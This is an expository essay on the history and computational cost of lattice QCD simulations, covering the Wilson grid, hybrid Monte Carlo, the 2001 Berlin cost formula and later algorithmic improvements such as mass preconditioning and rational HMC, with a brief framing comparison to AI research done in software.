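# Lattice QCD as a compute-limited science, and what it suggests for AI research done in software

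## What lattice QCD calculates and why it needs a computer

Lattice quantum chromodynamics, or lattice QCD, is a method for calculating the properties of protons, neutrons and related particles from the theory of the quarks and gluons inside them. It replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid of points, so that a computer can evaluate equations that nobody has solved by hand. The American physicist Kenneth Wilson published the formulation in 1974, and the first computed particle masses followed in 1981. Physicists now use the method to predict masses and decay rates and to study matter at very high temperatures. Lattice QCD accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a year's use on two flagship supercomputers, JUWELS in Germany and Perlmutter in the United States, according to *Machines and exascale computing in LQCD* by Krieg, Gregory and colleagues.

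### Quarks, gluons and the failure of the usual expansion

Protons and neutrons are hadrons, a family of several hundred particles that feel the strong force. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig proposed in 1964 that hadrons consist of smaller particles, the quarks. A proton contains three quarks, and a pion, the lightest hadron, contains a quark and an antiquark. Quarks carry a kind of charge called colour, and particles called gluons transmit the force between colour charges, much as photons transmit the electric force. Gluons also carry colour, so they act on one another, which makes the theory hard to solve. No experiment has isolated a single quark, which physicists call confinement.

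Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of these particles. Its few adjustable numbers are the strength of the force and the masses of the six types of quark. These should be enough to calculate the masses of all the hadrons, but the calculation takes more than adding up quark masses. The proton has a mass of 938 MeV (a unit of energy that particle physicists use for mass), while the up and down quarks inside it have masses of a few MeV each. Nearly all of the proton's mass must therefore come from the energy of the quarks' motion and of the gluon field.

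Physicists usually handle such a theory with perturbation theory, writing the answer as a series in powers of the coupling, which measures the strength of the force, and computing the first few terms. For electromagnetism the coupling is about 1/137 and the terms shrink quickly. In QCD the coupling falls towards zero in high-energy collisions, a property called asymptotic freedom that theorists discovered in 1973, so the series works well there. At low energy the coupling grows, and successive terms no longer shrink. *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (Gross, Klempt et al., 2022) restricts such calculations to energies well above roughly 250 MeV. Quarks bind into a proton at energies around and below that, where the first few terms give no usable estimate.

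### Wilson's grid

Wilson wanted to work on QCD as soon as he heard of asymptotic freedom, but he lacked the training to work with the existing, continuous version of the theory. He knew how to use grids from his earlier research on magnets and phase transitions. Thirty years later, he recalled in *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory* that a grid let him start original research at once instead of spending weeks or months absorbing other people's work. He also thought the idea was "a discovery waiting to happen", since Jan Smit and Alexander Polyakov had each reached it independently.

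*Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* (Ukawa, 2015) describes the three choices on which the formulation rests. The first is to use imaginary time. In ordinary time, quantum mechanics assigns each possible history of the fields a complex number exp(iS), where S, the action, is a quantity computed from that history. Contributions from different histories oscillate and largely cancel. Multiplying the time coordinate by the square root of minus one turns exp(iS) into exp(−S), which is positive under ordinary conditions. This has the same mathematical form as the probability of finding a warm magnet in a given state, and time behaves like a fourth direction of space.

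The second choice is the grid itself. Quark fields sit on the points, or sites, and gluon fields sit on the links between neighbouring sites. The distance between neighbouring sites is the lattice spacing, a. The third choice is to preserve gauge invariance, the central symmetry of QCD, exactly. This symmetry means that one can relabel the three colours independently at every site without changing any physical result. To preserve it, Wilson put a 3 × 3 complex matrix from the group SU(3) on each link, which translates the colour labels at one end of the link into those at the other. The gluon part of the action comes from multiplying the four matrices around each elementary square of the grid.

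The simplest way of writing the equation for quarks on a grid produces sixteen copies of each quark instead of one. Wilson removed the extra copies by adding a term that vanishes as the spacing shrinks to zero, but at any nonzero spacing this term breaks another symmetry of the theory, chiral symmetry. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya later proved that, under quite general conditions, some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Researchers therefore use several methods of putting quarks on the grid, and the results should agree only in the limit of zero spacing.

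Wilson obtained the first result without a computer. He calculated the energy of a heavy quark and antiquark held a distance R apart, using an expansion in inverse powers of the coupling that works when the coupling is very large. He found E(R) = σR, where the constant σ is called the string tension. The energy grows without limit as the quarks separate, so no finite amount of energy can pull them apart. This is called confinement. But a large coupling corresponds to a coarse grid. Ukawa estimates a spacing of about 0.5 femtometres (1 fm is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), compared with a proton radius of about 0.9 fm. Space is certainly smooth at that scale, so the calculation needed a finer grid, but the higher terms that might have extended it to one were too cumbersome to work out. Expansions worked out by hand therefore worked for very coarse grids and very short distances, but not for a proton on a fine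 grid.

### An average over a billion variables

What remains is to evaluate the theory directly. Any measurable quantity O is a weighted average over all possible gluon fields U:

⟨O⟩ = ∫ O(U) exp(−S(U)) dU / ∫ exp(−S(U)) dU

This is the path integral. On a grid it is an ordinary integral over a finite but large number of variables. A grid of 64³ × 128 points, a typical size in modern work, has about 34 million sites and four times as many links, or about 134 million. Eight real numbers specify each link matrix, so the integral runs over about a billion variables. Trying only two values for each variable would require about two to the power of a billion evaluations.

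Quark fields are described by anticommuting numbers, which a computer cannot handle directly, so theorists do that part of the integral on paper. The result involves the Dirac operator, a matrix that describes how quarks move through a given gluon field. A quark field has twelve components at each site (four for spin times three for colour), so the matrix has about 400 million rows and columns. Its determinant enters the weight, and its inverse enters most of the quantities that physicists want to average. The matrix is nearly all zeros because each site connects only to its neighbours, but its inverse is not, and storing the full inverse would take more than 10¹⁷ numbers. Physicists therefore solve for a few columns at a time.

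Sampling makes the integral tractable. Almost all gluon fields have a negligible weight, and one needs only a representative selection of those that matter. In *Numerical studies of gauge field theories*, Michael Creutz of Brookhaven National Laboratory described a program that makes a long series of random changes to the fields, under rules that cause each field to turn up in proportion to its weight. The oldest such rule, the Metropolis algorithm of 1953, works as follows:

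- change one link matrix at random;
- compute the resulting change in the action, ΔS;
- keep the new matrix if the action fell, and otherwise keep it only with probability exp(−ΔS);
- move to another link and repeat.

Each sampled state of the gluon field is called a gauge configuration, and a set of configurations with the same parameters is called an ensemble. The average of O over the ensemble approximates the integral. The statistical error falls as one over the square root of the number of independent configurations, so halving it takes four times as many. Calculations that include the quark determinant use a more elaborate algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, based on the same principle.

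### Reading a mass from a decay

Masses come out of the ensemble through correlation functions. To find the proton's mass, one creates a combination of three quarks with the proton's properties at one time, removes it at a time t later, and averages the result over all configurations. For large separations in imaginary time this correlation function behaves as

C(t) ≈ Z exp(−mt)

where m is the mass of the lightest particle with those properties and Z is a constant that depends on how the quarks were combined. Heavier states with the same properties also contribute, but their exponentials die away faster. Suppose C falls by a factor of 1.65 from each time step to the next. Since 1.65 is about exp(0.5), the mass is 0.5 in units of the inverse lattice spacing, and with a spacing of 0.1 fm this comes to roughly 990 MeV. The grid has to be long enough in time for the heavier states to disappear.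 It also has to be longer than one might expect, as Montvay (1985), in *Numerical Calculation of Hadron Masses in Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics*, pointed out: most calculations join the two ends of the grid, and a meson signal then travels around it in both directions and overlaps with itself.

The computer does the whole calculation in units of the lattice spacing. Physicists need one measured quantity to convert the results to metres or MeV, and others to fix the quark masses. In an early calculation at Los Alamos, Gerald Guralnik, Tony Warnock and Charles Zemach used the pion's mass and the strength of the long-range force between quarks as inputs. A calculation can't predict the quantities used as inputs, but it does predict the rest of the spectrum.

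### Three limits

A mass computed on one ensemble comes from a finite volume and a discrete lattice, usually with quarks heavier than those in nature. To get the physical mass, one has to take three limits, in which the volume goes to infinity, the lattice spacing goes to zero, and the quark masses go to their physical values.

The first is the continuum limit, in which the lattice spacing goes to zero. Physicists repeat the calculation at several spacings and extrapolate; Ukawa regards a spacing of about 0.1 fm or finer as necessary for a reliable result. The second is large volume. The box must hold the particle comfortably, and Ukawa gives 3 fm as the minimum for a proton. Montvay quotes a formula by Martin Lüscher in which the error from a finite box shrinks exponentially with the box length times the mass of the lightest particle in the channel under study, so lighter particles need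 bigger boxes. The third is the physical point, at which the quark masses take their real values. Light quarks take a lot of computing to simulate, so for decades physicists used heavier ones and extrapolated to the real masses with a theoretical formula, which introduced its own errors.

These requirements compete for the same computing resources. Halving the spacing in a box of fixed size multiplies the number of sites by sixteen. More samples cannot make up for falling short on any of the requirements, because the resulting errors are systematic. A larger ensemble on a grid that is too small reduces the statistical error but not the error caused by the grid's size.

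### The first numbers, 1979 to 1983

Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi began in 1979 with a toy theory in which each link takes only the values plus and minus one. Creutz then moved to SU(2), a simpler relative of QCD with two colours. *Monte Carlo study of quantized SU(2) gauge theory* used grids of up to 10,000 sites and left out quarks. Creutz held the string tension fixed while he made the grid finer, and the coupling fell as asymptotic freedom predicts. This was the first numerical sign that one theory could confine quarks at long distances and leave them nearly free at short ones. In *Asymptotic Freedom Scales* (1980) he extended the calculation to the three colours of QCD, again without quarks.

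Adding quarks, which real hadrons require, seemed at the time to need "formidable amounts of computer time", according to Physics Today's *Monte Carlo yields hadron masses* (1982). Within about a year, approximations had reduced the computer time needed, chiefly by leaving out virtual quarks. In 1981 Donald Weingarten computed hadron masses on a 12⁴ grid, with two colours and link matrices restricted to a finite set. Herbert Hamber and Giorgio Parisi used the full SU(3) on a 6³ × 12 grid, which has 2,592 sites, about 1/13,000 as many as the modern example above. At a spacing of 0.1 fm, a box six points wide would measure 0.6 fm, a third of the proton's diameter.

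Krieg and colleagues give the state of the art in 1983 as a nucleon mass of 1000(150) MeV, where the number in brackets is the uncertainty and "nucleon" covers both proton and neutron. They add that these early figures include work with SU(2) and with finite sets of link matrices. The measured value, 939 MeV, lies well within the range, but the test was weak because a simple guess is also only about one error bar from the computed value. The rho meson has two quarks and a mass of about 770 MeV, so one might guess that a particle with three quarks has one and a half times that mass, or 1155 MeV.

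Other results from the same period suggest that the agreement was partly luck. *Static hadron properties in lattice QCD* had good statistics and a grid long enough in time to separate the lightest hadrons from their excited states, but its mass ratios were far from experiment. It reported evidence that the cause was the grid's small spatial size, even though the grid was at least as large as most earlier ones. In *Hadron spectrum in quenched QCD on a 10³ × 20 lattice*, Lipps, Martinelli and colleagues (1983) obtained masses that were better than those from smaller grids and noticeably different from them.

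### Compute-bound: a claim to test

Practitioners concluded that they needed larger computers. In *QCD On a Cray*, Guralnik, Warnock and Zemach estimated that a VAX 11/780, a common laboratory machine, could study about 3,000 lattice points over many months, barely enough to contain a proton. On a Cray X-MP supercomputer they used 55,296 points and, after several hundred hours, calculated a proton mass of 989 MeV with a statistical error of 23 per cent. They wrote that significantly more computer time would significantly reduce the errors.

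This suggests calling a science compute-bound if its practitioners already have the equations, need no new measurements beyond a few that fix the parameters, and get results whose accuracy depends on how much arithmetic they can do. Lattice QCD seems to fit this definition as closely as any science, though there are reasons to doubt the fit on at least two of the three conditions, and it has to be checked against the historical record. The apparent fit makes lattice QCD a useful comparison for AI research done entirely in software, where experiments are also computations.

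The equations are the safer of the two, because high-energy experiments strongly support QCD. But Wilson worried in his anniversary talk that undiscovered coloured particles might add terms to it. If they did, no amount of computing with the present equations would produce the right masses.

The condition on arithmetic is more doubtful. Guralnik and colleagues were interested in Cray time, but their list of what a successful simulation needed put "physical and mathematical ingenuity" first and the computer last. In *Considerations on Numerical Analysis of QCD*, Hamber, Marinari and colleagues (1983) estimated that reasonably accurate masses might take about a hundred independent configurations on a grid of about 10³ × 20 sites. Most of their effort, however, went into choosing between competing algorithms, which had different biases and slowed down in different ways as the quarks became lighter.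 Looking back on thirty years of progress, Wilson credited better algorithms and a larger research effort as well as faster machines.

The definition allows for some of this, because the amount of arithmetic a calculation needs depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the operations reduces the error bar as much as a machine ten times faster would. A field can therefore always be short of computing power and still owe much of its progress to more efficient algorithms.

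## How one simulation works and what it costs

The Metropolis algorithm changes one link at a time. This works well for gluons alone, because the change in their action depends only on neighbouring links. But the determinant of the Dirac operator depends on every link in the grid. De Forcrand showed in *Fermionic Monte Carlo algorithms for lattice QCD* that the program therefore has to solve linear equations covering the whole grid to decide on a change to a single link. One pass over all the links then takes work proportional to the square of the number of sites. Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), which Simon Duane and colleagues proposed in 1987, instead moves all the links together in small steps. It became the standard algorithm for simulations with dynamical quarks, meaning quarks whose creation and annihilation in the vacuum affect the gluon field.

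### Hybrid Monte Carlo step by step

HMC starts by getting rid of the determinant. Simulations commonly give the up and down quarks the same mass, so the determinant enters the weight squared, and an identity turns the square into an integral over an auxiliary field φ:

(det D)² ∝ ∫ exp(−φ†(D†D)⁻¹φ) dφ

Here D is the Dirac operator and D† is its conjugate transpose. Unlike a quark field, φ consists of ordinary complex numbers, which a computer can store. The program can easily draw a φ with the right probability by filling a vector with Gaussian random numbers and multiplying it by D†.

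Next, the program gives every link a random momentum P. The momenta have no physical meaning. They let the program treat the links as the positions of particles in a mechanical system with total energy

H = ½ΣP² + S(U) + φ†(D†D)⁻¹φ

where S(U) is the gluon action. The program follows the motion of this system through a fictitious time, which has nothing to do with the time direction of the grid. The last two terms act as potential energy, and their slope gives the force on each link. Urbach, Jansen and colleagues, in *HMC algorithm with multiple time scale integration and mass preconditioning*, set out the usual "leapfrog" scheme. The force changes the momenta for half a step, the momenta move the links for a full step, and the force at the new position changes the momenta for another half step. A series of such steps, often about one unit of fictitious time long, makes up a trajectory.

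If the program could follow the motion exactly, H would stay constant and the field at the end of every trajectory would be a valid new sample. Finite steps change H by an amount ΔH, so the program finishes with a Metropolis test, using ΔH in place of ΔS, and goes back to the old field if the new one fails. Then it draws a new φ and new momenta and starts another trajectory. The test completely removes the error from the finite step size, so steps that are too long do not bias the result, but they waste time because the program rejects most of its trajectories.

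Larger grids need shorter steps. Errors from different parts of the grid add up at random, so at a fixed step size ΔH grows as √V, where V is the number of sites. ΔH also grows as the square of the step size, so the step must shrink as V^(−1/4) to keep the acceptance rate constant. Since each step takes work proportional to V, de Forcrand finds that the total work grows as V^(5/4).

### The solver and the quark mass

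The force is the expensive part. It contains the vector x = (D†D)⁻¹φ, which the program finds by solving

D†D x = φ

The links move at every step, which changes the matrix, so the program has to solve the equation again. The matrix is too large for direct elimination, so physicists use iterative solvers, typically the conjugate gradient method. This method starts from a guess for x and computes the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation. It combines the residual with the previous search direction to get a new one, moves x the best distance along that direction, and repeats until the residual is small enough. Each iteration multiplies a vector by D and by D†. Because every site connects only to its neighbours, one iteration takes work proportional to the number of sites.

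The number of iterations depends on the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. An eigenvalue measures how strongly the matrix stretches one pattern in the field. If the matrix shrinks a pattern almost to nothing, a large error in that pattern barely changes the residual, and the solver needs many iterations to remove it. For conjugate gradient, the number of iterations grows as the square root of the condition number of D†D, and this square root is roughly the condition number of D. The largest eigenvalue of D is of order one and the smallest is of order m_q a, the quark mass in lattice units, so Ukawa concludes that the number of iterations grows as 1/(m_q a). The up and down quarks are the hardest to simulate because they are the lightest.

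Light quarks also require shorter steps. Peardon, in *Progress in lattice algorithms*, a review from the field's 2001 conference, reported that the leapfrog scheme becomes unstable above a critical step size, which falls as the quark mass goes to zero. Lighter quarks therefore increase both the number of steps and the number of iterations per step, and the total computation grows with the product of the two. Ukawa (2004), in *The future Japanese Physics Program on Teraflops Computers*, estimated both numbers for a grid of 24³ × 48 points with a spacing of about 0.1 fm, simulated on a planned machine with 2,048 processors. The first column of the table gives the ratio of the pion's mass to the rho meson's, which physicists use to state how light their simulated quarks are. In nature the ratio is 0.18.

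| Pion mass / rho mass | Quark mass (MeV) | Solver iterations | Steps per trajectory | Days for 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44 | 517 | 116 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 870 | 189 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 14.5 | 1,507 | 322 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 2,884 | 611 | 629 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 8,591 | 1,806 | 5,372 |

From the first row to the last, the quark mass falls by a factor of 18, while the iterations increase 17-fold and the steps 16-fold. The running time rises about 200-fold, to nearly fifteen years. Ukawa titled the slide "Rather dismal number of days". The figures are based on fits to earlier runs with heavier quarks, so the last rows are extrapolations.

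### Generating configurations and measuring on them

A lattice project has two stages, generation and measurement. During generation, the program runs HMC and stores a configuration every few trajectories to build an ensemble. During measurement, it solves the Dirac equation on each stored configuration for a few chosen sources and combines the solutions, called quark propagators, into correlation functions. Many processors can share the grid during generation, but they cannot run successive trajectories of one chain at the same time, because each trajectory starts where the last one ended. Measurements on different configurations are independent, and other groups can use the same ensemble later for other quantities.

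Which stage takes longer depends on how the simulation treats quarks. In the quenched approximation, physicists leave out virtual quark pairs by treating the determinant as a constant, so generating configurations needs no solver. *Status of the CP-PACS Project*, a planning paper for a Japanese supercomputer built with lattice QCD in mind, allowed 22 days to generate 500 quenched configurations on a 64⁴ grid and 36 days to measure on them. In full QCD, which includes the virtual pairs, generating 2,000 trajectories on a grid with an eighth as many sites would take 65 days at a mass ratio of 0.6 and 187 days at 0.4.

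Experience with the finished machine confirmed the difference. *Performance of lattice QCD programs on CP-PACS* estimated that full QCD needs at least a hundred times as much arithmetic as quenched QCD. According to *Comparative Study of full QCD Hadron Spectrum and Static Quark Potential*, even on a grid of only 16³ × 32 points, running 5,000 trajectories at each of six quark masses would occupy the whole computer for about 160 days. On a 24³ × 48 grid, the same group expected to stop at a ratio of about 0.5, because adding one run at 0.4 would double the total computer time.

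### The Berlin estimate

By 2001 several collaborations had enough experience to estimate what full QCD with realistic quarks would cost. The annual lattice conference took place in Berlin that year and held a panel discussion on the question. Akira Ukawa presented an empirical formula for CP-PACS and JLQCD, two Japanese collaborations, based on their runs with two dynamical quarks. Lüscher (2002), in *Lattice QCD*, gives it in this form:

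cost per independent configuration ≈ 3.3 × (140 MeV / m_π)⁶ × (3 fm / L)⁻⁵ × (0.1 fm / a)⁷ teraflop-years

Here m_π is the pion mass in the simulation, L the length of the box and a the lattice spacing. A teraflop-year is the arithmetic done in one year at a trillion operations a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula counts independent configurations because successive trajectories produce similar fields. A program may have to run dozens of trajectories before the field has changed enough to be a new sample.

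Generating 1,000 configurations in a 3 fm box with a spacing of 0.1 fm takes 3,300 teraflop-years at the physical point, where every bracket in the formula equals one. Simulations of the time typically used much heavier quarks, with a mass ratio of about 0.6. Farchioni, Gebert and colleagues (2002) quote the same formula in terms of this ratio in *Numerical simulation tests with light dynamical quarks*. Using 0.6 in place of the physical value of 0.18 reduces the computation by a factor of (0.6/0.18)⁶, or about 1,400, to 2.4 teraflop-years. A computer that sustained a trillion operations a second, which Lüscher expected the field to have soon, would need about two and a half years for the heavy quarks and 3,300 years for quarks with their physical masses.

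Halving the lattice spacing multiplies the computation by 2⁷, or 128. A factor of 16 comes from the number of sites, and another 2 from the shorter steps that a larger grid needs. The remaining factor of 4 is plausible because the quark mass in lattice units is also halved, which means more solver iterations and still shorter steps. At the physical point, the computation for 1,000 configurations would rise to about 420,000 teraflop-years. Extrapolating to zero spacing requires ensembles at several spacings.

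Other estimates varied widely. *Future Perspectives in Lattice Field Theory* had already listed three for the same box, spacing and mass ratio, ranging from 2.5 to 150 teraflop-years depending on how the physicists put quarks on the grid. In Berlin, the large collaborations estimated the computing needed to repeat the best quenched mass calculation in full QCD, and Peardon summarised their answers as 10 to 100 teraflop-years. Wittig, in *Cost of dynamical quark simulations*, went higher, with 95 teraflop-years for quarks half as heavy as the strange quark and 550 for quarks an eighth as heavy. His fit agreed with an earlier one on how the computing needed depends on the pion mass, but he did not know why its prefactor was about ten times larger. Gottlieb, in *Cost of dynamical quark simulations with improved staggered quarks*, expected a few tens of teraflop-years for a type of lattice quark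 that needs less computing. He warned readers that his previous twenty years were evidence of "my inability to estimate the time and effort" involved.

Published figures differ even for the Japanese formula. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* (2009) derives from it 25 teraflop-years for 1,000 configurations at a pion mass of 300 MeV and "more than 600" at the physical mass. But the formula's sixth-power dependence on pion mass would alone raise 25 to about 2,400, which is much closer to the 3,300 that follows from Lüscher's version.

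All these figures for light quarks were extrapolations, since the formula came from runs with quarks far heavier than the real ones. In *Actions for dynamical fermion simulations*, Jansen thought the formula a good guide despite a large uncertainty, but feared that the true cost would be even higher, because very small eigenvalues of the Dirac operator should become common near the real quark masses. The formula had the cost rising as the inverse sixth power of the pion mass, which corresponds to the inverse third power of the quark mass. *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice* reports that new algorithms had reduced this to the inverse first power within about five years. A footnote in *SuperB* (2007), a design report for a particle collider, explains that lattice physicists call the steep rise in cost at small quark mass the "Berlin wall", after the city where the conference took place.

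### Why a steep power law is not an exponential

A lighter pion needs a bigger box, but the Berlin formula treats pion mass and box size as separate choices. De Forcrand had already linked the two in 1997. The square of the pion mass is proportional to the quark mass, so to keep the box a fixed number of pion sizes across, the number of points along each side, which he also calls L, has to grow as 1/√m_q. He estimated that the computation HMC needs to produce an independent configuration grows as V^(5/4) m_q^(−7/2). Since V is L⁴ and 1/m_q grows as L², the computation grows as L⁵ × L⁷ = L¹². A similar analysis of quenched QCD gave him L⁶. Doubling the number of points along a side therefore takes about 4,000 times as much computation in full QCD and 64 times as much in quenched QCD.

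The twelfth power depends on a judgement about how quickly successive fields become independent. De Forcrand considered and rejected a more optimistic assumption that gives L¹¹. The Berlin formula also gives L¹¹ if the spacing stays fixed and the box grows as the pion gets lighter. So de Forcrand's estimate, which is based on the structure of the algorithm, agrees to within one power of L with the Berlin formula, which is fitted to actual running times.

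Both are power laws, and the word "wall" makes them sound worse than they are. On a graph of computing required against quark mass, the point where the curve seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph, and so on how much computing is available. By the Berlin formula, ten times the computing allows a pion about 1.5 times lighter. Because quarks in nature have some mass, getting from the mass ratio usual in 2001 to the real one takes a finite increase, about 1,400 times the computing.

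Extra computing power would achieve much less if the computation needed grew exponentially with the side of the grid. Suppose it doubled with every point added to the side. A computer 4,096 times as fast could then add twelve points, taking the side from 24 points to 36, or from 240 to 252. If the computation grows as L¹², the same computer doubles the side in both cases, to 48 and to 480. For decades, computers have become faster by a roughly constant factor every few years. Under a power law, the side then also grows by a constant factor in each period, whereas under an exponential it gains the same few points each time. A program ten times as efficient would likewise add only about three points, unless it removed the exponential growth.

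In this example, the exponential requires more computation than L¹² only on large grids, above about 75 points a side if the prefactors are equal. de Forcrand cautioned that his exponents apply to large volumes and small quark masses, and that only numerical experiments can supply the prefactors. The power law was steep enough to be a serious obstacle for the machines of 2001. Lüscher concluded that the computers then on the way would not let physicists vary the lattice spacing, box size and quark mass over a wide range, and he called for new algorithms and several years of purely technical work on them.

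## The algorithms that made light quarks affordable

According to Urbach and colleagues, the inverse third power of the quark mass in the Berlin formula is the product of three factors, each of which physicists expected to grow as one over the mass: the number of solver iterations per solution of the Dirac equation, the number of solutions per trajectory, and the number of trajectories per independent configuration. Martin Hasenbusch noted in *Speeding up the Hybrid-Monte-Carlo algorithm for dynamical fermions* (2001) that physicists had worked a good deal on the iterations and the trajectories but had paid little attention to the step size, which sets the number of solutions. Much of the progress of the next few years came from work on the step size.

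### Mass preconditioning

Hasenbusch proposed splitting the quark determinant into two factors. In the form that Urbach and colleagues use, the split is

det(D†D) = det(D†D + μ²) × det(D†D / (D†D + μ²))

where μ is an adjustable number. The product is the same for any μ, so the physics does not change. The first factor behaves like the determinant of a heavier quark, and the second corrects for the difference. Each factor gets its own auxiliary field φ and so exerts its own force on the links.

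Suppose the eigenvalues of D†D run from 10⁻⁶ to 1, a condition number of a million. With μ² = 10⁻³, the eigenvalues of both factors run from about 10⁻³ to 1, so each condition number is only about a thousand. The forces become weaker, and in practice the program can take steps about twice as long. The gain is limited to about a factor of two because computing the force from the second factor still requires solving an equation with the original matrix D†D. The program does this half as often, but each solution takes as many iterations as before.

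Hasenbusch tested the idea on the Schwinger model, a two-dimensional theory of electrons and photons that physicists often use to try out algorithms. On a 64 × 64 grid, the split reduced the number of matrix multiplications per trajectory by 14 per cent at the heavier of two quark masses, from 21,669 to 18,681, and by half at the lighter one, from 74,550 to 37,038. The saving was larger at the lighter mass because standard HMC had to shorten its step from 0.04 to 0.022, while the split version only went from 0.054 to 0.051.

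Hasenbusch and Karl Jansen then tried the split in four-dimensional QCD. *Accelerating Hasenbusch's acceleration of Hybrid Monte Carlo*, by Ali Khan and colleagues, reports that the speed-up there was also a factor of two. Ali Khan's group gained a further 5 to 20 per cent in production runs by dividing the matrix differently. The toy model, which needs a tiny fraction of the computing, had therefore predicted the first result in QCD quite well, but it did not show what the split would achieve in combination with an older idea.

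### Multiple time scales

James Sexton and Donald Weingarten had proposed in 1992 using different step sizes for different forces. The force from the gluon action is large but takes almost no time to compute, so a program can take several short steps for it within each long step for the quark force. This helps when the force that takes longer to compute is also the weaker one, because a weak force allows a long step.

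Mass preconditioning made this arrangement of the quark force possible. The force from the second factor shrinks roughly as μ², so a small μ leaves most of the quark force in the first factor, where the equations are easier to solve. *Accelerating the Hybrid Monte Carlo algorithm* describes an early trial by the QCDSF collaboration, in production runs in 2003. The runs needed less than a third of the computation that standard HMC required, but separate time scales added only about 20 per cent to the speed. The collaboration expected the gain to grow at lighter quark masses.

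Urbach and colleagues (2005) chose μ to suit the time scales. Their lightest quark had a mass of 22 MeV, on a grid of 24³ × 32 points with a spacing of about 0.08 fm. The part of the quark force that took more computation was, on average, about 42 times smaller than the undivided force. A trajectory took 10 steps for this part, 60 for the part that took less computation and 300 for the gluons. The new method needed about 56,500 matrix multiplications per trajectory. With both improvements switched off, a trajectory needed about 240 solutions of the hard equation and 720,000 matrix multiplications, the latter estimated from a few trajectories.

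They also compared their program with earlier runs by Boris Orth, Thomas Lippert and Klaus Schilling, who had used plain leapfrog steps. After allowing for the number of trajectories between independent samples, the new method needed about half as many matrix multiplications at a quark mass of 66 MeV and about a seventh as many at 34 MeV. Both ratios are rough, since the sampling times were uncertain by about a third and the older program had a better-prepared solver. The same runs show much larger gains, about 20-fold and 46-fold, if one counts only solutions of the hard equation and ignores the extra work for the heavier quark.

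Physicists used the method before they fully understood it. Urbach and colleagues concluded that the size of the forces could not fully explain the benefit, because the force from the heavier quark was nearly as large as the undivided force but still allowed longer steps. Clark (2006) argued in *The Rational Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* that the benefit came from smaller fluctuations, because several auxiliary fields sample the determinant better than one. Later measurements in *Status and challenges of simulations with dynamical fermions* (2012) support only part of this explanation. Splitting the determinant into three drastically reduced the fluctuations in the overall strength of the force, but did little to improve the random estimate of the force itself. The acceptance rate depends on how much the energy error varies, and a noisy force estimate doesn't necessarily make that variation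 large.

### Domain decomposition

Lüscher used distance to separate the parts of the calculation that take little computation from those that take a lot. His method adapts a procedure the mathematician Hermann Schwarz introduced in 1870 for solving equations in regions of complicated shape. The program divides the grid into blocks, coloured alternately like a chessboard. It solves the equation inside all the blocks of one colour while holding the values in the neighbouring blocks fixed, then does the same for the other colour. Blocks of the same colour don't depend on one another, so many processors can work at once with little communication.

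Repeating this procedure leads to the right answer, but slowly. Lüscher therefore ran only a few cycles at a time, to give a standard iterative solver a rough approximation to the inverse matrix. Kennedy reports in *Algorithms for Lattice QCD with Dynamical Fermions* (2004) that this made the solver two to three times faster. The tests used a 48³ × 24 grid on eight nodes of a PC cluster, with quark masses between 0.2 and 0.7 times the strange quark's.

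Lüscher's HMC variant uses the same blocks to split the determinant into one factor for quarks confined to single blocks and another for the coupling between blocks. The size of a block keeps the smallest eigenvalues inside it away from zero, however light the quark. The force between blocks takes longer to compute because it involves the whole grid, but it is weak and depends little on the quark mass, so the program can use a long step for it. Some links stay fixed during a trajectory, so the program shifts the blocks from time to time to make sure every link is updated.

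Urbach and colleagues also tabulated the number of hard solutions this method needed on the same grid. The plain leapfrog runs needed about 2.6 times as many at 66 MeV and 10 times as many at 34 MeV. They designed their own method partly as a simpler way to get the same benefit. *Twisted mass lattice QCD* (2007) likewise presents the combination of mass preconditioning and time scales as a response to Lüscher's success.

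### Rational HMC

Standard HMC relies on pairs of quarks with equal mass. The strange quark has no such partner, so its determinant appears only once, and the calculation requires the square root of the matrix D†D. Staggered quarks, a popular type of lattice quark, come in four copies, and reducing them to one requires a fourth root. Until the mid-2000s, most physicists used the R algorithm for these cases. It has no accept-or-reject test, so its results depend on the step size. The usual step was about two-thirds of the light quark's mass in lattice units, and Clark notes that users rarely repeated the calculation with shorter steps to remove the error.

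Kennedy had warned that with too long a step, the R algorithm would "just quietly get an incorrect answer", whereas HMC would reject nearly everything, which is hard to miss. De Forcrand and Owe Philipsen later measured one such error in the critical quark mass, the mass at which the transition between ordinary matter and hot quark matter changes its character. Using a step of half the quark mass made their estimate 33 per cent too high.

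Michael Clark and Anthony Kennedy's rational HMC replaces the root with a ratio of two polynomials, written as a sum of simple fractions:

x^(−α) ≈ Σ c_k / (x + b_k)

When x is the matrix D†D, each fraction requires solving an equation with a slightly different matrix, D†D + b_k. A multi-shift solver, which mathematicians had developed by 1995, finds all of these solutions with about as much computation as finding one. Twenty terms or fewer make the approximation as accurate as the computer's arithmetic, whereas a plain polynomial would need about a thousand. The program can then use the usual Metropolis test to remove the step-size error.

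The same tool can also split the quark force in another way. The program writes the determinant as the product of n equal roots and gives each root its own auxiliary field. For a quark of mass m, this reduces the force from the slowest patterns in the quark field from order 1/m² to order (1/m²)^(1/n). In tests with staggered quarks on a 16⁴ grid, Clark found that the leapfrog scheme became unstable with one field but not with two or three. More accurate integration schemes, which the instability had made useless, then gave another factor of two. With these schemes, the work grows as V^(9/8) instead of V^(5/4), where V is the number of sites, so doubling every side of the grid multiplies the gain by about 1.4.

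Clark ran this method with the quark masses and grid that Urbach and colleagues had used, and it performed about as well as theirs. The two methods can also be combined. In a simulation with a strange quark, that quark can serve as the heavier quark in mass preconditioning with no extra computation. For one type of lattice quark, solving for the light quarks then took only about 10 per cent of the total solver time. For the staggered quarks of the MILC collaboration, on a grid of 24³ × 64 points, the combination is exact and needed seven to eight times fewer operations per trajectory than the approximate R algorithm.

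### Deflation and multigrid

The methods so far mostly reduce the number of hard linear systems to solve. Each system still takes longer to solve as the quark gets lighter, because the matrix shrinks some patterns on the grid almost to nothing. These patterns, called low modes, are a tiny fraction of the total, but they determine the number of iterations.

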